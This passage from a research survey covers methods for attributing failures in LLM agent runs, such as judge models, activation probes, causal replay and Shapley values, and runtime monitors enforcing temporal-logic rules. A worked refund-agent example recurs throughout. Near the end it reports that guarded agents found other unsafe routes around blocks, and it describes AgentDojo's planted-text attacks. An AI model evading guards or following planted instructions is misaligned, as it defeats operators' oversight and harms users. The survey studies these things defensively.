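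*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first gives a model the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps. The model writes down how the task should go and where it might fail. FALAT withholds the steps at this stage because a run can be consistent with its own early mistake, as the refund run is after step 2. FALAT then summarises the run at three levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps. For each pair of these, the model decides whether the later step builds on the earlier one, repeats it, corrects it, is unrelated to it or introduces a new error. FALAT discards steps whose effects never reached the final answer. The model then judges whether fixing each of the three best candidates would have produced the right answer, and compares the top candidate with the steps up to two away from it.

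FALAT found the labelled step in 46.0% of the short runs with one model and 29.1% of the long runs with another. On the long runs, its answer was within five steps of the label about half the time, which would still save a person a lot of reading.

### Learning what successful runs look like

Asking a model to reason about every run is slow, and training one on failures requires experts to label them. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose OAT, a method that learns from about 100 successful runs. A language model reads each run, and a small network learns to reproduce how the model's activations change from step to step. On a failed run, each step's score is the squared distance between its activations and the network's reconstruction of them, and steps with high scores are suspected errors.

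Yeh and colleagues tested OAT on 88 failed runs in which they had labelled every step that contributed to the failure. OAT identified these steps with an F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5. But an ordinary anomaly detector that scored each step separately reached 0.41, so modelling the course of the run added little. On Who&When, the three steps with the highest OAT scores included the labelled one in 45.1% of runs, against roughly 29% for three steps picked at random.

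An unusual step is not necessarily the one where the trouble began. Failed attempts to recover from a wrong click may look strange even when the click itself looked ordinary. SOAP, the method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, tries to correct for this. It scores steps by comparing their activations with those from other failed runs, whose steps need no labels. It then passes part of each late step's score back to the earlier steps that received the most attention (the weight a model gives to earlier text) when the model read the late step. Passing scores back raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the long ones. SOAP does need some labelled runs to choose its settings.

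### Why published scores are hard to compare

Deng and colleagues combine the short and long runs, Rafi and colleagues report them separately, and Zheng and colleagues use only part of each group. These studies also use different models. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues provide the most even comparison, running every method with Qwen3.5-9B on the same random halves of the benchmark, without the correct answers. Their comparison includes Wang and colleagues' CHIEF, which also builds a graph of causes, and ErrorProbe, in which a model proposes explanations and checks them.

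| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log | 17.5% | 11.5% |
| Step by step | 10.6% | 16.1% |
| Binary search | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| OAT, top step only | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| CHIEF | 28.6% | 3.5% |
| ErrorProbe | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

CHIEF's scores depend heavily on the model and on who runs the test. Wang and colleagues themselves report 45.6% and 29.3% for CHIEF with DeepSeek-V3.2, almost the same as FALAT's best figures. When Rafi and colleagues ran CHIEF with the same model, they got 30.0% and 10.3%.

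The gap between elaborate methods and plain prompting may also be shrinking. When prompted directly, Terra scores about 47%, weighted by the benchmark's mix of short and long runs, which is close to DeFA's 48.9% to 52.7%. Deng and colleagues did not try DeFA with Terra, so it is unclear how much the graphs would help such a strong judge.

### What the judge's activations contain

Zheng and colleagues asked whether a model that names the wrong step has nonetheless picked up information about the right one. They used seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model read the failed runs, and the researchers recorded its activations at the last token of every step, at two places in each layer. For each place they trained a probe, a simple classifier that gives a step the score

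s = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, rescaled to a common range, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the labelled steps get high scores. On new runs, the probe's answer is the step with the highest score.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to bring this information into the model's answer, using a method they call grafting. A model has many attention heads, small components that each gather information from earlier text. On the training runs, the researchers looked for the heads that paid most attention to the labelled step just before the model answered, and for the heads that contributed most to the step number the model wrote. On a new run, they choose a step by a vote among up to five heads of the first kind, then push the output of the second kind towards that step's number.

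| Method, range over seven models | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of three prompts | 11.1–23.8% | 3.6–17.9% |
| Probe | 36.5–47.6% | 17.9–28.6% |
| Grafting | 22.2–38.1% | 10.7–28.6% |

Grafting beat the best prompt for every model on both groups of runs. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the short runs, accuracy was 14.3% with the best prompt, 30.2% with grafting and 47.6% with the probe.

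Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer but don't express it. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not. Activations also reflect where a step stands in the run and which agent took it, so a probe can learn the annotators' habits, such as a preference for early steps, as well as signs of an error. Grafting has the same advantage because it uses the labels to choose which heads vote.

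All of these activations come from the judge, a separate model that reads the log afterwards. If a probe on the judge pointed to step 2 of the refund run, that would not mean the refund agent had detected its own mistake.

### A rule that reads nothing

Naagarajan and Streif object that a method can score well on some benchmarks without reading the run. They built SILENT-Bench, a set of customer-service runs based on τ-bench in which agents fail without a crash. To label a failed run, they replayed its tool calls on a fresh database and checked after each step whether the correct changes could still produce the right final state. The decisive step is the one after which this becomes impossible. In the refund run that would be step 5, because the agent could still have paid the right amount until the €40 left the account, whereas under Who&When's definition it is step 2.

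If the agent could still have reached the goal when the run ended, it failed by omission. For these failures, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, usually by handing the customer to a human. On three of their sets of runs, always naming the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and no method they tried did as well. A GPT-4o judge often blamed one of the first steps instead.

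The researchers acknowledge that these high figures come largely from the labelling convention. On two other sets, with more harmful actions or longer runs, the same rule scored 15% and 41%. In a larger collection of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) had a decisive step that replay could verify. Naagarajan and Streif tested such rules on 38 failures with a verified step. The best was right 44.2% of the time, hardly better than the 42.5% expected from guessing in these very short runs.

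They propose judging a method by its positional lift:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

Each positional rule names the step at the same position in every run, either the first, the middle or the last. On Who&When, the best rule for short runs is to name the first step, which is right in 15.9% of them, and the best for long runs is to name the last, which is right in 12.1%. Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to ten published results, which came from CHIEF, RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT. In RAFFLES, one model proposes a step and others check the reasoning. AgenTracer is a model trained on failed runs, and CORRECT looks up known patterns of error.

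| Method | Lift on short runs, in points | Lift on long runs, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAFFLES | 35.7 | 15.5 |
| AgenTracer | 21.4 to 27.0 | 8.6 (could be chance) |
| CORRECT | 22.2 | 5.1 (could be chance) |
| CHIEF | not included | 17.2 |
| Best original Who&When result | 9.5 (could be chance) | −3.4 (could be chance) |

A slightly cleverer rule, always naming the second step, is right in 26.0% of the short runs, which is more than the best original result. The scores of RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT are still clearly higher, as are the later scores of Terra, FALAT and SOAP. The criticism therefore weakens the earliest results on Who&When much more than the recent ones. Naagarajan and Streif found no reliable advantage for any method they tested themselves on agent runs, but they used older or smaller models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B.

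### When no single step is to blame

An omission is hard to assign to a single step. If the refund agent looked up the order and then handed the complaint to a colleague, one annotator might blame the handover and another the misunderstanding that led to it. Naagarajan and Streif tested how much this matters by telling a judge, Mistral Small, that the decisive step in an omission is the one where the agent gives up. The judge's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another, which means that much of its apparent error had come from using a different definition of the decisive step.

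Individual steps may also have mattered in the other 530 of the 596 failures. The replay check finds only the point at which a goal becomes unreachable, and an earlier step may have made success much less likely while leaving it possible. Measuring that would require changing the step and letting the agent continue. The share of failures with a point of no return also depends on the work. It was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telephone support, but 7.6% for a coding agent, whose edits can usually be undone. The coding agent's share rose to 52.4% when the researchers asked only whether the correct patch could still be applied, without requiring the program to pass its tests.

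Another problem is that a run may contain more than one error that needs correcting. Suppose the refund agent uses the 20% rate and also looks up the wrong order, with a price of €300, and pays €60. Correcting only the rate gives €30 and correcting only the order gives €40, but the right refund is €20. Unless the agent would notice the other error by itself, no step meets Who&When's definition. Rafi and colleagues allow for this by defining the answer as the smallest set of steps whose correction would save the run, which here contains both lookups. But they evaluate FALAT on single steps, because the benchmark's labels give only single steps.

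Runs often contain several errors. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent runs in which people marked the errors, 81.1% of runs contain more than one, and the average is four. Yeh and colleagues therefore label every step that was wrong given what came before it, stayed uncorrected and contributed to the failure, even if correcting that step alone would not have prevented the failure. Annotators still have to judge from the log whether an error contributed.

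## Testing a step's effect by replaying the run

An analyst can test what a correction would have changed by replaying the run. In the refund run, the analyst restores the moment before step 2, makes the agent open the current policy, and lets it continue. If the agent then usually pays €20, but usually pays €40 when the analyst replays from the same point without changing anything, opening the outdated policy affected the amount it paid.

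### A run as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each determined by a fixed rule from earlier variables and chance. Shah treats each action, each tool result and the outcome of a run as variables. An intervention overrides one rule and keeps the others, so the change carries through the rest of the run. The complaint stays the same, so its difficulty can't confound the result, as it can when comparing separate runs.

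Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, offers five interventions.

| Operation | Example in the refund run |
| --- | --- |
| Redraw a step | Let the agent choose again at step 2 |
| Force an action | Make it open the current policy at step 2 |
| Change a result | Let it open the same page, but with a rate of 10% |
| Edit the history | Remove the 20% rate from the prompt before step 4 |
| Swap the model | Let another model take over from step 4 |

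The planning-grid experiment, in which models continued the same run with different histories, is an example of editing the history. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that uses the same operation to test whether a failure came from how the scaffold manages the prompt. The system keeps the run so far fixed, changes only the text the model receives at one decision, and compares samples from the two versions. Rerunning the whole task would take more compute, and later steps might diverge for unrelated reasons.

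### Restoring the run

To replay part of a run, the software has to restore both the agent and its environment to their earlier state. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restart the agents from the beginning. Until the chosen step, they answer each request to a model or tool with the recorded reply, after checking that the request matches the recorded one. From that step on, the models and tools are live. This rebuilds what the agents had in their prompts, but any database or website the agents changed has to be reset separately. Canale and Soulis work in a simulated shop, so they can repeat all the earlier actions, and they check that each result matches the recorded one byte for byte.

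Luan and colleagues tested their method on 536 failed web runs by three teams of agents. Rerunning from the task alone reproduced the failure in 68.0% of attempts, and replaying the run up to the failing step reproduced it in 80.8%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the software reused two or three recorded events, and 26 when it reused nine or more. The live part of a replay remained unpredictable. In one case, a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but was rejected during the replay.

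A saved state can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested 24 saved states of an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. The restored copies always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states contained the environment's data but not its position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

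Comparing the copies with each other would have missed this fault, and so would comparing only the final results, which were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to measure how well a restored run agrees with the live one before interpreting a replay. They reviewed several replay methods, including Shah's, and found no such measurement reported for any of them.

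Restoring a model is harder than restoring a database, because the same request can produce different replies. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025), 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different replies, which were the same for the first 102 tokens. Willison quotes He's explanation that the tiny numerical differences behind this arise because the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load. With software that removes the influence of the other requests, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a customer of a hosted model can't install that software. Shah got exact repetition from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

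Exact repetition matters when the analyst wants to know what would have happened in this particular run, with the same random outcomes. If the analyst instead wants to know how likely the agent is to fail after a change, they can estimate this from several continuations, and the restored agent only needs to have the same probability of taking each action as the original.

### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

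Shah's main method redoes each step in turn. It keeps all earlier steps as recorded, lets the agent choose again, runs the task to the end many times and counts the failures. Because every later step is also redone, even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter.

Suppose the refund agent opens the outdated policy half of the time. When it does, it has a 5% chance of noticing the expiry date just before paying and correcting the amount.

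| Redrawn step | Reruns that pay €20 |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Read the complaint | 52.5% |
| 2. Open the refund policy | 52.5% |
| 3. Look up the order | 5% |
| 4. Compute the refund | 5% |
| 5. Issue the refund | 5% |
| 6. E-mail the customer | 0% |

Redrawing step 1 also gives the agent another chance at step 2, so reading the complaint seems to matter as much as opening the policy. Shah solves this by picking the latest step whose redrawing still changes the outcome, meaning that the confidence interval for its effect excludes zero. After this step, which Shah calls the point of commitment, redrawing no longer rescues the run.

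In the example, the answer depends on how many reruns the shop does. Shah uses a bootstrap interval, which estimates how much the result varies by repeatedly resampling the reruns. The interval excludes zero only if at least four reruns come out well. With 20 reruns per step, this rarely happens at a step where each rerun has a 5% chance of coming out well, so the rule leads to step 2 about 95% of the time. With 200 reruns, it leads to step 5 about 99% of the time. The extra reruns therefore change the answer from the policy step to the payment step, whereas more data would normally just make the answer more precise. An analyst can avoid this by deciding beforehand how large an effect has to be to count. Shah's own test did not reveal the problem because redrawing the steps after the important one had no significant effect.

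*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) tested Shah's rule on an artificial run with four steps: a retrieval, a tool call that usually acts on what the retrieval found, and two steps that don't affect the outcome. In Mahale's worked example, redrawing the retrieval lowered the average outcome from 1 to 0.5, while redrawing the tool call lowered it only to 0.95. The rule picked the tool call in all 60 simulated runs.

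Mahale's alternative reuses the original random numbers for all later steps, so a later step changes only if something it depends on changes. The two irrelevant steps therefore have exactly zero effect. The retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of the 60 runs. Mahale does not consider Shah's rule wrong. Shah's rule finds the point where the outcome became inevitable, while the alternative finds the step whose own action made the difference.

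The alternative can also miss the effect of a step that matters. In about one run in ten, the tool call did the opposite of what the retrieval suggested. The retrieval's direct influence on the outcome and its influence through the tool call then cancelled out, so its measured effect was zero. Language models add another difficulty because the same random number can select different words once two prompts differ.

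Neither method can detect a mistake that the agent always makes. If the outdated policy is the top result of every search, the agent will open it again whenever the analyst redraws step 2, and the measured effect will be zero. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often a redraw changed the action. To detect such a mistake, the analyst has to force a different action.

### Dividing an effect between two steps

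Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose the refund agent calculates the wrong amount and then skips a check that would have caught it. If the analyst redraws either step, that step has a 0.3 probability of going wrong again, independently of the other.

| Steps kept as recorded | Chance of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 1.00 |
| Only the calculation | 0.30 |
| Only the skipped check | 0.30 |
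| Neither | 0.09 |

Redrawing either step while keeping the other lowers the chance of failure by 0.7, so the two effects add up to 1.4. But redrawing both steps lowers it by only 0.91, so adding the single-step effects counts part of the effect twice.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this. It adds the recorded mistakes back one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the chance of failure. If the calculation comes first, it raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.30. If it comes second, it raises it from 0.30 to 1. Its share is therefore

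½ · (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ · (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

The skipped check gets the same share, and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah tested the software on an artificial run with this structure and got 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step.

The Shapley value also helps when either mistake alone would cause the failure, as with the agent that used the wrong rate and looked up the wrong order. Redrawing only one step changes nothing because the other mistake still causes the failure, so both single-step effects are zero. With the same probability of 0.3, the Shapley value gives each step 0.245.

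The calculation requires runs that combine a new earlier step with a recorded later one, and the agent might hardly ever produce such a run. For example, an agent that has just read "10%" would not normally pay €40. Mahale's own measure of direct effects has the same weakness. In the artificial run, when the redraw changed the retrieval, the agent would have chosen the recorded tool call only about 10% of the time. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 64 for six steps to about 7 × 10^19 for 66, so Shah's software samples random orders instead of trying every combination.

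### A placebo for repairs

If an agent succeeds after a correction, the success may be due to chance rather than the correction. When Luan and colleagues restarted their 536 failed runs without any guidance, up to three times each, 6.9% succeeded. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. One failed task was to find out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the pages the agents opened did not contain the data. After a restart, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but wrote that it was based on general weather patterns.

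A success rate after repairs is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces steps and reruns what follows, and reports that it turned 42.7% of failed runs into successes with minimal changes. Luan and colleagues intervened at steps with visible symptoms and gave the agent advice that fitted the symptom. They repaired 20.1% of failures this way, compared with 3.7% when they intervened at random steps. Replay alone cannot explain that difference, which could come from the choice of step, the advice or both.

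Canale and Soulis's benchmark, ReplayRCA, includes a placebo. A model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the run to the moment before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is

causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

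The model can't send instructions to the agent, because the software discards or shortens free text in the replacement action. A program, rather than a model, checks the result by comparing refunds, cancellations, stock and e-mails with what the task required.

The researchers tried to exclude failures that were just bad luck. Small agents made 792 first attempts at generated tasks, and 124 ended in a clean failure. After two more attempts at each of those tasks, the agents had failed 78 of them at least twice out of three. The researchers then replayed each run from its first irreversible action and kept those in which the agent recovered at most once in five tries. This left 62 failures, with an average recovery rate of 3.5%. The placebo was still necessary because replaying the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success in 27.7% of continuations.

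Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. But none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is little help in choosing a model. Settings mattered as much as the choice of model. When allowed to reason more, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to +47.4, which would have put it fourth. Five of the 62 failures remained unrepaired in every continuation by every model.

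The researchers also made GPT-6.1 Sol always choose the last step but let it choose the action. Its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. Always choosing the last step is a poor way to repair these runs, though it does well on some benchmarks scored by labels. But when the models picked the last step themselves, 90% of the continuations succeeded, typically because only a final action was missing.

Small differences between repairs can have large effects. In one 44-step run, the agent failed to send a complete e-mail about a refund. Nine models rewrote the e-mail at step 43. After each rewrite, the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five after the original e-mail. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed in all its continuations, compared with three successes in five with the original amount, so this repair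 scored −60.

Replay can also test the effect of an omission. In ReplayRCA, replacement actions that made the agent read something it had skipped scored +41.1 on average, compared with +46.5 for those that redid a faulty operation. The two groups come from different runs, so this small gap is weak evidence that the effects differ.

### Repairing a run before it ends

In the second part of ReplayRCA, models act as a live supervisor, a monitor that can also replace an action. Before every irreversible action, 17 times per run on average, the supervisor decides whether to intervene, but it can intervene only once. Canale and Soulis mixed the 62 failures with 25 successful runs and subtracted 5 points for each intervention.

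| Supervisor | Net score, all 87 runs | Live repair, 62 failures | Repair after the fact, same failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | +47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | +32.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | +37.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | +45.2 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the better models at repairing finished runs but had the lowest score as a supervisor. It scored 14.5 points lower as a supervisor than at repair (95% interval 5 to 23), and no other model's scores differed significantly between the two roles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, was one of the two best supervisors, even though 41 of the 62 failures came from its own runs without extended reasoning.

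Sol intervened in all 62 failures, but it lost points by intervening too early. In 81% of these cases it made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors, and in 40% of the runs it acted earlier than the step it named when it could see the whole run. An agent that reads the right document early can still make its mistake later, and by then Sol had used up its one intervention. Low effort may be another reason, since Sol wrote about 1,000 tokens per decision, while the two best supervisors wrote about 6,000 and 9,000.

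All the failures came from three weaker agents and most of the successes from a stronger one, but supervisors do not seem to have simply distrusted the weaker agents. If they had, they would have interrupted the weaker agents' successful runs more often than the stronger agent's. They interrupted 8% of the weaker agents' successful runs, compared with 18% of the stronger agent's.

All of this took place in one simulated shop with small agents. The researchers also tried to collect failures from the stronger agent, but 210 attempts produced none that met their criteria. It remains unknown whether better agents' mistakes are harder to repair.

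### Removing one search result

Replay can also measure the effect of a single piece of evidence. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B answer 1,000 questions, with up to four Wikipedia searches per question. For each document the agent had read, they deleted it from the search results, kept everything before it and reran the rest of the run. They compared the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns with those of the original run.

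One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first search returned a page that gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A reader with only this page could not answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search. The researchers call such pages bridge evidence.

Across 23,322 deletions, a document's effect on the run had almost no correlation (−0.026) with its usefulness to a separate model that received only the question and that document. By the researchers' measure, 35.7% of the documents helped the agent but not the separate model. The researchers acknowledge that this figure adds little to the correlation, because 36.9% of the documents had a positive effect on the run and very few helped the separate model. The figure would have been 35.6% even if the two measures were unrelated.

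The researchers did not rerun the searches with nothing deleted, so some of the 36.9% may reflect chance differences between runs, which can occur even at the temperature of zero they used. Such noise would also make the two kinds of usefulness look less correlated than they are. Deleting a single document had a median effect of zero on the answer, the next search and the number of turns.

The agent's original searches provide better evidence for the role of bridge documents. Names and topics that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant documents. The researchers could not confirm that these names and topics came mainly from the documents they had classed as bridges.

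### Cause, repair and blame

For the refund run, a replay might show that opening the outdated policy caused the failure and that changing the payment to €20 would have repaired it, without showing who is to blame.

A step's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. Opening the outdated policy did harm compared with opening the current one, but not compared with opening an even older one that allowed 25%. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training search agents, rewarding an action only for doing better than other actions available at that point. If two searches would have been equally useful, neither gets credit over the other.

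A repair can work at a step where nothing new went wrong, such as step 5 of the refund run. Canale and Soulis accept such repairs because a shop mainly wants to know whether a correction works. A developer who wants to stop the mistake from recurring would find the answer about step 2 more useful.

Blame depends on what someone knew and was supposed to do, and probabilities don't measure either. If the outdated page had no date and the shop had left it in the policy folder, most people would blame the shop, even though the agent's choice at step 2 had the largest effect. Shapley values don't help here, because a careless step and one that followed instructions get equal shares if their effects are equal.

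Mahale points out that since August 2026, people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions in the EU have had a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right doesn't cover which step inside the system produced the result. An investigator would need logs to find that out, and the duty to keep them has been postponed to December 2027.

### Costs, and when replay is impossible

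Replaying every step takes a lot of computation. If each replayed run is as long as the original, redrawing each step of a 66-step run 20 times takes about 44,000 steps. ReplayRCA avoided this by testing only the steps that models had picked, but the study still took 66,074 model calls, including 6,258 continuations. Canale and Soulis estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 10 points between two models would require about 84 failures, and a difference of 5 points about 337.

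Meng and colleagues reduce the cost by replaying only some decisions. A small model first predicts the effect of every action, d. The software then replays each action with a known probability q and corrects the prediction with the observed difference D:

estimate = d + (D − d)/q if the action is replayed, and d if not

Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the true difference is 1 and the software replays one action in four. The estimate is then 3.4 for a replayed action and 0.2 for the others, which averages exactly 1. Single estimates can therefore be far off, so the method suits training on thousands of decisions better than explaining one failed run. In training, it led to a share of questions answered correctly with complete evidence about 4 percentage points higher than a method that used the same amount of replay.

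Some runs can't be replayed. An agent can't take back an e-mail to a real customer or pay a real refund 20 times, and Shah restricts the method to mock tools for this reason. A real customer can't repeat a conversation without remembering the first one. Websites change, and a provider may retire the model. A shop can simulate the customer or the website, but the result then applies to the simulated version.

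Replay also becomes impossible if the log lacks the necessary information. Mahale's requirements include the full inputs and outputs of each step, the outside data the agent read, the exact versions of the model and its software, and a label for every tool that is unsafe to run again. Repeating the original random draws also requires a record of how each random number was generated. Mahale considers this record the most important item to plan for, because developers can include it with no extra effort when they design the system but can't add it afterwards.

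## Monitoring a run while it is under way

Replaying a run can show how a shop could have avoided a wrong refund, but it can't recover the €40 already paid. To stop the payment, a monitor has to act before step 5, without knowing how the run will end. Mistakes also do more harm during a run than afterwards. An analyst who wrongly suspects a finished run loses some time, but a false alarm during a live run can delay a customer, occupy a member of staff or ruin a task that would have succeeded.

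A monitor can check the run against written rules, or it can estimate the risk of failure and raise an alarm when the estimate is high enough.

### Rules about the order of events

Some rules need only the current tool call, such as a limit of €100 per refund. Others depend on earlier steps, and linear temporal logic is a language for writing them down. It starts with propositions, which are true or false at each step, and combines them with operators about time:

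- "always φ" is true if φ holds at every step.
- "previously φ" is true at a step if φ holds there or held at an earlier step.
- "φ since ψ" is true at a step if ψ held there or earlier, and φ has held at every step after that.
- "eventually φ" is true at a step if φ holds there or will hold at a later step.

The rule that the agent may not pay a refund unless it has read the policy becomes

always (refund → previously policy-read)

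where the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". In the refund run, the rule matters only at step 5, the one step where "refund" is true.

| Step | Refund | Previously opened any refund policy | Previously opened the current policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read the complaint | no | no | no |
| 2. Open the refund policy | no | yes | no |
| 3. Look up the order | no | yes | no |
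| 4. Compute the refund | no | yes | no |
| 5. Issue the refund | yes | yes | no |
| 6. E-mail the customer | no | yes | no |

If "policy-read" means that the agent opened any refund policy, the run passes, even though the agent read the outdated version and paid too much. If it means that the agent opened the current one, the monitor blocks the payment. The formula is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on how the monitor's developers translate events into propositions. The stricter translation works only if the monitor can check which version is current.

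"Since" is useful when a condition can lapse, as in Bollig's rule for merging a patch. If the shop might change its policy during a long run, it could require

always (refund → (no-policy-change since policy-read))

so that the agent has to read the policy again after every change.

Checking such rules takes very little memory. "Previously φ" is true now if φ is true now or if "previously φ" was true one step ago, so the monitor only has to store one yes-or-no value. The same method works for "since". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns each rule into a small automaton and updates it with every action, which takes far less time than asking a language model to judge each call.

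Rules about the future are harder to enforce, because a required act can still follow until the run ends. Xiao and colleagues therefore classify each rule in an unfinished run as satisfied or violated, either for now or permanently. Their monitor blocks a call only if it would make a violation permanent. Paying before reading the policy is a permanent violation, because no later step can change the order. If the shop requires an e-mail after every refund, the refund run violates that rule after step 5, but only for now, since the agent can still send it.

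### Enforcing rules on live agents

Agent-C, presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), checks each tool call before execution. It translates the run so far, the proposed call and the rules into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether the run could still satisfy every rule. If not, the model has to write a different call. One rule lets an agent look up an order only after it has successfully identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C can query the shop's database for facts that don't appear in the run, such as which card the customer used.

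Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench.

| Agent and tasks | Runs that kept all rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
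| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |

They also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a PayPal account when the original payment was by card. Sonnet 4.5 did the forbidden thing in 29% of these without Agent-C and in none with it.

The perfect scores follow from the design, since Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks an encoded rule. The scores don't cover rules that nobody encoded. The right-hand column is harder to interpret because it excludes tasks completed while breaking a rule. Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 may have completed anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5% of the retail tasks, depending on how many of its rule-breaking runs completed the task. The 80.5% with Agent-C could therefore be a gain or a small loss in tasks completed. Agent-C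 also raised Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a much less favourable result. In one study on τ-bench, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". Agent-C may have avoided it because its rules covered every breach the evaluation counted, leaving no other unsafe route. Neither result shows how often a guard makes agents fail in general, and the survey gives most of the field's main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

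How the software responds to a violation also affects how well an agent follows the rules. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on tasks with a prescribed procedure and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. The tools did simple arithmetic, so the difficulty lay in following the procedure. In one setting, the software blocked a violating call and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged. This raised the average scores of five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which improved from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered the scores of two that already did well. In another setting, the software ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Three models then scored lower than with no enforcement (the paper's text says this setting was the worst for four models, but its table shows three). Kimi-K2.6, for example,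 scored 0.83 without enforcement, 0.89 with warnings and 0.72 when violations could end the run.

Models that broke the rules on order often still got the right answer. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls. The wrong order did no damage in these artificial tasks. Blocking can itself do damage, however. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a run halfway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If a monitor stops the shop's refund agent between the payment and the e-mail, the customer receives money without an explanation, and a colleague who finds the ticket open may pay again.

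### Rules on recorded runs

Real logs may lack the events that a rule refers to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded runs from existing benchmarks against five rules of the form "no risky action without an earlier approval". The risky actions were deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can lead agents into harmful actions, the rules fired on 70.1% of the runs in which the attack succeeded and on 29.3% of ordinary runs (36 of 123).

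The false alarms occur mainly because AgentDojo's logged runs contain no approvals. The condition "previously approved" is therefore never true, and the rules fire on every risky action, just as a list of forbidden words would. In the banking tasks, where moving money is normal, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs.

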